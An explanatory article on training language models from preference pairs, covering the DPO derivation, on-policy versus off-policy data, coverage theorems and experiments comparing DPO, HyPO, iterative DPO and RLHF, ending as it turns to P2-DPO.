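# Training a model on preference pairs drawn from its own outputs

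## What preference pairs are and where the responses come from

Many language models and image generators go through preference training late in their development. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same request, mark the better one in each pair, and adjust the model to favour responses like those. Part of the appeal is that people and AI models alike find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, as Lambert observes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook.

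A developer can sample the responses from the model being trained, or take them from people, other models or a dataset someone else has published. This choice affects which of the model's faults appear in the responses and so can be corrected. It is easy to confuse with the choices of when to collect the data and who judges them.

### One prompt and two answers

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

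$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $m$ tokens, and $y_{<j}$ denotes the tokens before the $j$-th. The model is a policy, $\pi$, that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over all possible responses. Sampling a response means drawing one from that distribution, so sampling twice from the same prompt can give quite different responses.

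Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* with a tourist's question about which places to visit in Paris. One sampled answer recommends Notre-Dame, and the other advises skipping Paris for the French countryside. A judge prefers the Notre-Dame answer, so it becomes the chosen response and the countryside answer becomes the rejected one. The prompt, the two answers and the judge's verdict together make a preference pair.

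As Lambert points out, the "chosen" answer only has to be preferred to the other answer in the pair. Both answers may be wrong, or both right, and a model can still learn from the pair. The countryside answer would have been chosen if the other answer had insulted the tourist. Judges often grade on a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the grade to a winner and a loser before training. Image generators use the same format, with two pictures for one caption, though their loss function needs some changes.

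### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from such verdicts, a training method needs some account of how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the response with the higher reward wins more often, though not always:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A reward lead of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to both leaves these probabilities unchanged.

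The model assumes that preferences are consistent, but pooled preferences may not be. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give an example with three people who each rank three answers consistently. Two of the three prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, so a reward that a developer fits to many people's judgements is an approximation.

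Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry model in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs a score for any prompt and response, by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ over the pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. They then train the policy to score well without straying too far from where it began, by making the quantity $J(\pi)$ as large as possible:

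$$J(\pi)=R(\pi)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]$$

The first term, $R(\pi)$, is the average reward over the prompts in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

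It is zero when the two policies agree on every response and positive otherwise. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from just before preference training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from it. The $y\sim\pi$ under the expectation signs means that both averages run over the policy's own responses, so a response that the policy almost never gives contributes almost nothing to either average, unless its reward is extreme.

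### How DPO follows from the RLHF objective

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Lambert goes through the short derivation line by line in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF.

Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization of

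$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing the denominator by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that, at the cost of a leftover term $-\log Z(x)$ that the policy cannot influence. What remains is a true KL divergence, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore

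$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy's probabilities are the reference policy's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy gave only the two Paris answers, each half the time, and the Notre-Dame answer had a reward 1 point higher. The best policy would give the Notre-Dame answer 73% of the time with $\beta=1$, 88% with $\beta=0.5$, and practically always with $\beta=0.1$.

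For a real model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it sums over every possible response. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward: how much more likely a response has become than it was under the reference policy, on a log scale, times $\beta$. Any policy, together with its reference, defines such a reward. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the awkward $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears on both sides and cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^{*}$ and asking it to make the observed verdicts as probable as possible yields the DPO loss:

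$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}[\,-\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r))\,],\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward of the policy in training. Computing the loss for each pair requires the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and the reference model. Before the first update the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update then pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. This push is strong when the implicit reward ranks the pair incorrectly and fades once it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty, which no longer has its own term, enters the loss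 only through the reference policy in the denominator of the implicit reward.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so a policy can lower it even while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Lambert shows this happening in a real run with a one-billion-parameter model. DPO also averages over the pairs in a dataset, $(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}$, whereas RLHF averages over the responses the current policy produces, $y\sim\pi$. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case in which a policy minimizes the DPO loss perfectly and still puts probability on a response that appears in no pair and that the reference policy never gives. DPO therefore depends heavily on the dataset's coverage, meaning how well it includes the responses that another policy would give.

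### Who wrote the responses, and when the data arrive

On-policy data are responses sampled from the current policy or a very recent version of it. Off-policy data come from any other source. Online and offline describe when the data are collected. Online training collects new responses or labels as it proceeds, while offline training uses a dataset fixed beforehand.

Whether training is online or offline is a separate question from whether its data are on-policy or off-policy, though people often treat the two distinctions as one because they usually coincide in practice. Even the formal definitions can overlap. Guo and colleagues define online preference learning as requiring fresh samples from the current policy, which makes it on-policy almost by definition, though they add that an online method could mix in older data and so be off-policy. A team that samples pairs from its model, freezes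 the file and trains on it for a week is working offline with data that were on-policy at the start. If the team instead trains on a daily stream of fresh comparisons between a competitor's answers, it is working online and off-policy throughout.

Four common procedures fall on this grid as follows. PPO, in the last row, is proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

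| Procedure | Who writes the responses | When the data arrive | Who usually judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Often other models or an older checkpoint (off-policy) | Before training (offline) | People or an AI model, once |
| Iterative DPO | The policy as it stood when the round began (on-policy, then ageing) | Between rounds (online, in batches) | A reward model, an AI judge or the policy itself |
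| DPO with live AI feedback | The current policy at every step (on-policy) | At every step (online) | A separate language model |
| RLHF with PPO | The current policy at every step (on-policy) | At every step (online) | A reward model that learned from earlier pairs |

PPO, in the last row, samples a response from the policy, scores it with the reward model, and raises or lowers the probability of its tokens depending on whether the score was better or worse than expected. The preference pairs are used only to train the reward model, and they are usually offline and often off-policy. So the policy learns from its own current responses, but the reward model that scores them has often been trained on responses from other sources. Guo and colleagues make the same point about iterative DPO when a reward model supplies the labels.

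DPO on a fixed dataset can start on-policy. The procedure in *Direct Preference Optimization* samples both responses from the reference policy, which is also the starting point of training. The typical DPO run is off-policy from its first step because it reuses public datasets full of other models' answers. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) isolates the timing of sampling by comparing two learners that start from the same model. The offline learner draws every response from the starting policy, whereas the online learner draws the responses of round $t$ from a policy that already reflects the first $t-1$ observations.

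### On-policy is a matter of degree

A sample is strictly on-policy only until the next update. Guo and colleagues distinguish two gaps between the policy and its training data. The first exists from the start if another model wrote the responses. The second grows during training because the policy changes while the dataset stays fixed, even if the policy wrote every response itself. To check that the first gap is real, they compared the probabilities that GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, assigned to its own summaries and to summaries of the same kind from Google's PaLM 2-S. It assigned clearly lower probability to the PaLM 2-S summaries than to its own, even the rejected ones.

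Even PPO trains on slightly stale samples. It samples a batch from the policy at step $t$ and then optimizes on that batch, so the policy moves away from the one that generated the samples. Its loss contains the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to move the policy much further on old samples.

Iterative DPO samples responses once per round, so they become out of date as the model trains. If a round lasts the whole run, the method is offline DPO, and if it lasts a single batch, the method is online DPO, which the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes as using two new responses and a new label at each iteration. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes in a footnote that iterative methods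 are, strictly speaking, only partially online.

Practitioners use "on-policy" even more loosely. Lambert writes that, for preference data, the term commonly means only that the responses came from the current family of models. A stricter definition would be hard to meet with human labelling. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and a small one costs around $500,000. By the time the last batch arrives, the team may well have a newer model than the one that wrote the responses.

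The policy that writes the samples has a different role from the reference policy in the KL penalty, and the two may be different models. In the online procedure of *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, the sampling policy changes every round, but the penalty always measures divergence from the original model. Some versions of iterative DPO instead reset the reference to the latest model. *BPO* (2024) argues for using whichever policy collected the samples as the reference.

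### Who judges is a separate question

The choice of who labels the pairs is separate from where the responses come from. People can judge a model's own samples, an AI judge can label answers that people wrote, and a model can grade its own responses. The early experiments on live AI feedback are best known for a result about on-policy data, but they also show how much the labeller matters.

In those experiments, Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness tasks. At each step the policy generated two responses to a prompt, the much larger PaLM 2-L picked the better one, and the policy was updated with DPO. They used an AI judge because a visible change in behaviour took about 2,000 steps, or some 256,000 samples, and human labels at that pace would have cost too much. They trained the comparison model with ordinary offline DPO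 on an existing human-labelled dataset. On the summarization task, its win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online model's kept climbing. Human raters preferred the online model's summaries in 64% of comparisons and the offline model's in 8%, and the rest were ties. On harmlessness, they preferred the online model's responses in 60% of comparisons and the offline model's in 4%.

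These are large margins, but the two runs differed in both the source of the responses and the source of the labels. A further test with smaller judges helps separate their effects. With Gemini Pro as the automatic evaluator, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of summarization comparisons when PaLM 2-L was the judge during training, 47% when the judge was the smaller PaLM 2-S, and 36% when the judge was the same size as the policy. Human raters found a much smaller gap in that last comparison, 3.41 against 3.46 on a five-point scale. The policy wrote its own responses in all three online runs, so on-policy sampling did not guarantee a win over off-policy responses with human labels. When a fixed reward model was the live judge, the resulting policy won under 30% of comparisons against the one trained with PaLM 2-L as the judge.

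### One round of building pairs from a model's own outputs

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a full-scale version of the procedure. The company makes small models for phones and laptops, with 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters. The preference stage starts from a checkpoint already trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The starting data is about a million conversations from open and proprietary datasets.

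For each conversation, the checkpoint writes five responses. These are added to the answers already in the dataset, either one from an instruction dataset or two from a preference dataset. A jury of language models scores all six or seven. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, and the rest are discarded. When an outside answer ties with one of the model's own, the pair uses the model's own to keep the data close to what the model would produce.

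Before training, a further round of AI revision improves the chosen responses for instruction-following prompts, so some of them are no longer entirely the model's own. Filters then remove weak pairs and unwanted behaviour, leaving around 700,000 conversations. Liquid AI trains on these for two epochs, using variants of the DPO loss that divide each response's implicit reward by its length. Although the recipe is built around self-sampling, Liquid AI describes the dataset as offline, with a mix of on-policy samples and off-policy references.

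Liquid AI then merges several checkpoints into one. An iterative recipe would instead sample new responses from the updated model, to the same or new prompts, have the judge score them, and build a second set of pairs. The new responses contain fewer of the mistakes that the first round made unlikely, so the judge gives its lowest scores to whatever is now worst. In either recipe, a self-generated rejected response is only the worst of a few samples. For a competent model and an ordinary prompt, it may just be dull or contain a small mistake.

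## What has been proved about coverage

A preference dataset contains only a few of the vast number of responses a model could give to each prompt. Coverage is the basis for theorems about what training on those few guarantees about the rest. Most of these theorems compare DPO on a fixed dataset with methods that keep sampling from the policy as it learns.

### Global and local coverage

Suppose a policy $\pi$ gives some response 20% of the time, while the policy that supplied the training data gave it 2% of the time. The ratio is 10: the dataset has a tenth as many examples of that response as a dataset from $\pi$ would have. The largest such ratio, over all prompts and responses, measures how badly the data can under-represent what $\pi$ does. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, take the reference policy as the supplier and define global coverage as a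 single limit on this ratio for every possible policy:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}\qquad\text{for all }\pi$$

"Every possible policy" includes one that always gives the reference policy's least likely response, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least one divided by that response's probability under the reference policy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{249}$ responses of 53 tokens, the length limit in Song and colleagues' summarization experiments, so at least one has a probability of $10^{-249}$ or less. $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is still finite, because a language model gives every sequence a nonzero probability, but it is too large to give a useful guarantee.

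Local coverage asks for the same limit only from policies inside a KL ball, meaning those whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\varepsilon}\qquad\text{for all }\pi\text{ with }D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\varepsilon$$

This condition applies to fewer policies, so $C_\varepsilon$ never exceeds $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ and may be far smaller. But $C_\varepsilon$ can still be huge, because KL divergence is an average. A policy that gives some response 1% of the time can have a KL divergence of only about 1 even if the reference policy gives that response $e^{100}$ (about $10^{43}$) times less often.

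### A policy that fits the data and still goes wrong

To prove that DPO needs global coverage, Song and colleagues construct a case with three responses, only two of which the reference policy gives. We can illustrate this with numbers from the earlier Paris example, which had an even split between two answers and a reward 1 point higher for Notre-Dame. We keep $\beta=1$ and add a third answer, an insult, that the reference policy never gives.

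| Policy | Notre-Dame | Countryside | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Best policy | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
| A policy with the same DPO loss as the best one | 66.2% | 24.3% | 9.5% |

The policy in the last row is the best policy with both of its probabilities multiplied by $e^{-0.1}$ and the remaining probability given to the insult. Both implicit rewards fall by 0.1, so the difference between them is still exactly 1 and the DPO loss is unchanged. The loss doesn't penalize the insult because no pair contains it. But the policy's KL divergence is infinite, since it gives a response that the reference policy never gives, so the RLHF objective $J$ is minus infinity, the worst possible value.

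Song and colleagues generously assume that DPO's implicit reward is close to the true reward in absolute terms, with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ on the reference policy's responses, although the loss constrains only differences between rewards. In the table, that error is 0.01. The probability that moves to responses the reference policy never produces is $1-e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}}}/\beta}$, which increases as $\beta$ gets smaller. At $\beta=0.1$, the same error moves 63% of the probability to those responses.

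The proof shows that such a policy exists among those that fit the data, but not that gradient descent finds it. Real language models also never assign a probability of exactly zero. If the reference policy gave the insult once in $10^{20}$ responses, the policy in the last row would have a KL divergence of about 4 instead of infinity, but it would still insult the tourist one time in ten.

When the responses in the dataset lose probability, which other responses gain it depends on how the model generalizes. Song and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 numerical features that determined its true reward. They trained on 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and an online reinforcement-learning method made the unseen best response more likely, even while the preferred responses in the dataset lost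 probability. So a falling probability for the chosen responses, which Lambert saw in a real DPO run, need not be a sign of failure. The researchers then repeated the DPO run with 500 responses that shared no features, so that comparing two of them gave no information about any other. This time, DPO raised the average probability of the responses outside the data regardless of how good they were. A language model's responses do share features, but nobody can list them or check in advance that they will lead the model to favor better responses.

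### What a bounded reward model changes

RLHF's best policy gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference model, because it multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor. This requires the reward model's output to be finite. Song and colleagues point out that their counterexample also breaks RLHF if the learned reward for the third response grows without limit, so they assume that every reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. This assumption is reasonable in practice, since developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. DPO has no equivalent safeguard, because its implicit reward is the logarithm of a ratio and has no built-in upper limit.

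The bound on the scores limits how far an RLHF policy can move. The logarithm of the policy's probability ratio is $\hat r(x,y)/\beta-\log Z(x)$, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward. By Jensen's inequality, $\log Z(x)$ is at least the average of $\hat r/\beta$ over the reference policy's responses. The KL divergence is thus at most the difference between two averages of $\hat r/\beta$, each between $-R'/\beta$ and $R'/\beta$:

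$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

Local coverage of a ball with this radius is then enough for RLHF, whereas DPO needs global coverage:

$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})\le O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}}}\big),\qquad J(\pi^{*})-J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})\le O\big(C_{2R'/\beta}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}}\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. Both proofs show that a trained policy falls short of the best one by at most the reward error on responses from those two policies. Training controls this error only on the reference policy's responses, and the coverage constant limits how much larger it can be on responses from the other two policies.

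The theorem gives a reason for online methods to do better, but its bound is too loose to show how much better. With $R'=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the KL ball has a radius of 100, which is larger than any KL divergence that Song and colleagues report for their trained models, including DPO. A probability ratio inside the ball can still reach $e^{100}$. The theorem also bounds an average over prompts and responses, so a policy can satisfy the bound and still do something terrible once in a million conversations.

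### On-policy samples without labels

DPO puts no penalty on responses outside its dataset. One remedy is to sample responses from the policy during training and penalize those. Song and colleagues call their version hybrid preference optimization, or HyPO. Each step computes the DPO loss on a batch of fixed pairs. The current policy then generates new responses, and the algorithm applies the KL penalty to them without needing anyone to label them. In the Paris example, the insult would appear in about one sample in ten, and the penalty would make it less likely.

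The comparison of the two methods used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries, and two sizes of the open Pythia model. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries from each model, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
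| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of chat quality, rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, its score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but stayed almost the same with HyPO, at 8.09. The HyPO run also penalized long responses, so the KL penalty may not be the only reason it outperformed DPO. The HyPO run took 18 hours, compared with 3 for DPO.

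HyPO helps separate two uses of on-policy samples, constraining the policy and collecting new preference labels, because it uses them only for the first. This was enough to beat DPO, but HyPO's win rate on summarization remained below PPO's. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not explain all the benefits of online RLHF.

### How each round improves the next round's data

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed because the reference policy supplies all the labelled data. In on-policy training, the data come from the policy being trained, which changes with each update. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, by Kim, Yun and colleagues, analyses how coverage changes as a result.

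The analysis uses a simplified policy with $d$ fixed features $\phi(x,y)$ and a list of weights $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$$

Training amounts to finding the weights $\theta^{*}$ of the best policy. A comparison between two responses gives information about a weight only if the responses differ in the corresponding feature, so coverage here compares variances. Let $C(r)$ be the largest ratio of a feature's variance under the best policy to its variance under a sampling policy, over all sampling policies within distance $r$ of $\theta^{*}$. Then $C(0) = 1$, and in general $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$ and may be much smaller.

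Kim and colleagues prove that one round of DPO, on $n$ pairs from a policy at distance $r_k$, brings the policy to a distance $r_{k+1}$ that satisfies, leaving out constants,

$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

A shorter distance improves coverage, which makes the next distance even shorter. Suppose training starts at distance 4, coverage is as bad as possible ($C(r)=e^{2r}$), and each round uses 3,000 pairs.

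| Round | Distance before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2,981 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.3 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.02 |

The three rounds use 9,000 pairs. A learner that drew all of them from the initial policy would have the starting coverage constant of 2,981 throughout and end at a distance of about 0.58. It would need about 8 million pairs to match the on-policy result.

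The full theorem is less dramatic once the noise in the verdicts comes in. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ from a starting distance of up to $R$, the two approaches need roughly

$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C(R)\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The coverage constant is usually the largest factor in the number of samples needed. It multiplies $1/\varepsilon^2$ for samples from the initial policy but only a logarithm for on-policy samples. With $R=4$ and the same coverage constant of 2,981, an error of 0.1 takes about 298,000 offline pairs or 11,000 on-policy pairs. An error of 0.01 takes about 30 million offline pairs or 160,000 on-policy pairs. The 160,000 comes from the term $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, which reflects the randomness of the verdicts and which no sampling scheme in the analysis removes.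 Once this term dominates, the on-policy advantage stays at a factor of $C(R)/R^2$, or 186 here.

The result's most important assumption is that the first batch is large enough to contain the signal. In the worked example, batches of 100 pairs would give a first-round distance of about 5.5, worse than the starting distance of 4, so the guarantee would never take effect. The minimum batch size is roughly the coverage constant. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no learner starting from the initial policy, online or offline, can avoid this requirement in the worst case. If good responses are so unlikely that the first batch contains none, no verdict can favour one. On-policy training speeds up learning only after the signal appears.

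The proof also assumes that the features stay fixed, whereas training a real model changes them, and that some setting of the weights reproduces the best policy exactly. The judge's verdicts must follow the true reward, because with a biased judge the policy converges on what the judge prefers. The offline figure is a worst case, derived from a deliberately unfavourable starting policy, so an ordinary offline run may do better.

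In practice the gap between offline and on-policy training is modest. Kim and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model with a reward model as the judge. Three passes of DPO over a fixed dataset raised its length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 32.0% to 41.3%, while three successive on-policy rounds raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%. On TL;DR the offline run reused the pairs from the on-policy run's first round, so both runs started with responses from the same model. The offline run levelled off early and got worse after its first pass, while the on-policy run kept improving. That fits the theory, in which the benefit comes from refreshing the samples.

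Refreshing the reference policy as well is riskier, because each round then multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. In the two-answer Paris example with $\beta=1$, the probability of the Notre-Dame answer would rise from 73% after one round to 95% after three and 99% after five, far past the best policy under the original objective. Kim and colleagues tested REBEL, a method that trains on differences in reward and resets the reference in this way. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracted the reward already absorbed in earlier rounds was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%.

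### Two rounds with designed data

The same analysis also gives a reason to add some off-policy data. Statisticians who can take only a few measurements use G-optimal design, which chooses them to minimize the largest variance of any prediction. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that some choice makes this largest variance, suitably scaled, equal to the number of features $d$, however many candidate measurements there are.

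Kim and colleagues adapt the idea to comparisons, which reveal only differences between responses. For each prompt, their algorithm computes a distribution over responses that best measures how the features deviate from their average. It then solves a second design problem to set how often to use each prompt. The combined distribution depends on the features and not the policy, so a developer could build this part of the dataset before training.

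Each of the two training rounds draws half its data from the designed distribution and half from the current policy. The designed half of the first round's data guarantees an estimate accurate enough in every direction that the updated policy's own samples cover the best policy well. The second round uses those samples to sharpen the estimate. The number of pairs needed grows as $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ and does not depend on the coverage constant. The method also does not rely on a lucky first batch, because the designed responses supply contrasts that the initial policy would rarely produce.

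The algorithm is hard to compute because it has to solve a design problem for every prompt over all possible responses. This is feasible for a short list of responses but not for free text. Kim and colleagues' experiments do not include this sampler. The result is still notable because the fastest learner in a theory of on-policy training gets half its data from a source other than the model being trained.

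### Why a reward model gets more out of the same labels

The coverage results are puzzling because the policy's new samples in RLHF add no information about what people want. After the initial labels are collected, the reward model does all the scoring. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem based on this observation. It assumes that every reward function the reward model can represent corresponds to a policy the language model can represent, and vice versa. If training also optimizes both perfectly, RLHF and DPO have the same set of solutions, whatever the coverage of the data.

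This result is consistent with Song and colleagues', although the two appear to conflict. If the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, the labels don't determine the score of an unseen response in either method. Song and colleagues bound the reward model, which rules out extreme scores for RLHF but also breaks the exact correspondence the equivalence requires.

Real models do not behave as the equivalence theorem predicts. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR offline and online, using the same starting model, preference labels and DPO loss and changing only the training pairs. For the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model of the same size ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. At 1.4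 billion parameters, offline DPO reached 49.7%, and a second pass over the data raised that to 52.2%. One online round from the original starting model reached 56.1%. One online round after offline DPO reached 59.3%, with no additional human labels.

Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. Better control of KL divergence cannot be the whole reason, since the offline and online runs used the same form of regularization and HyPO still performs worse than PPO. Nearly tripling the online data by adding prompts barely changed the result, which counts against the idea that extra samples help by making the optimization easier. The benefit also persisted when all the labelled summaries came from one model, so it did not depend on training the reward model on responses from many policies. Tang and colleagues had concluded from their own experiments that on-policy samples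 are valuable in themselves, but Swamy and colleagues object that this leaves the mechanism unexplained.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging is easier than generating. A rule for recognizing a good summary may be simple even if the policy that writes good summaries is complicated, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data. Fitting a reward model first and then optimizing against it restricts the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO has to search all policies. To support this explanation, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger one did no better.

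The later version adds two experiments meant to remove the difference in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. The first asked for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further online round raised that only to 23.2%. The second scored each summary by its word overlap with a hidden human summary. An ideal judge would have to know the hidden summary, and could then produce a top-scoring one by copying it. The online round did not improve the overlap score (0.352, against 0.354 for offline DPO).

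Both results match the prediction, but neither excludes other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better, and a theory based on coverage would also predict a small gap. The overlap experiment is harder to explain by coverage, but a reward model without access to the hidden summary is inaccurate, so online training would gain little from it under any theory.

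*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) approaches the question through what the reward model and the policy can represent. Developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy (6 billion parameters against 175 billion in one well-known OpenAI project), and either model may be too limited for its task. The outcomes below assume unlimited data and perfect optimization.

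| | The policy model can represent the best policy | The policy model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The reward model can represent the true reward** | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| **The reward model cannot** | DPO does at least as well as RLHF | No general winner; if the two models have matching limits, RLHF and DPO tie and online DPO can beat both |

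In the top-right cell, RLHF wins because it finds the correct reward and then the best policy within the model's limits. DPO instead fits the preference judgments as closely as those limits allow. Training on fresh samples does not fix this, even with a sampling scheme that brings online DPO's objective close to RLHF's. On-policy data therefore does not explain every advantage of RLHF over DPO.

Shi and colleagues also have a result for limited data that supports the idea that judging is easier. They construct a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ possible features. With $n$ pairs, DPO's estimation error shrinks no faster than $d/n$, while a reward learner that looks for a small set of relevant features reduces its error to about $k\log d/n$. With 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 100,000 pairs, these rates are 0.1 and 0.0009, ignoring constants. DPO loses the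 advantage because a reward that is simple in terms of the features may not be simple when expressed through the policy's weights.

### Can DPO learn a response the reference policy would never give?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion from the mathematics of DPO, that it cannot learn a response the reference policy would never give. They argue that the gradient vanishes for such a response, and that the response would make the KL divergence infinite, so training confines the policy to responses the reference policy already gives. They use this conclusion to justify training only on the model's own responses in *P2-DPO*, a method for reducing hallucinations in models that answer questions about images. The model writes its own preference pairs from enhanced and degraded versions of each picture.

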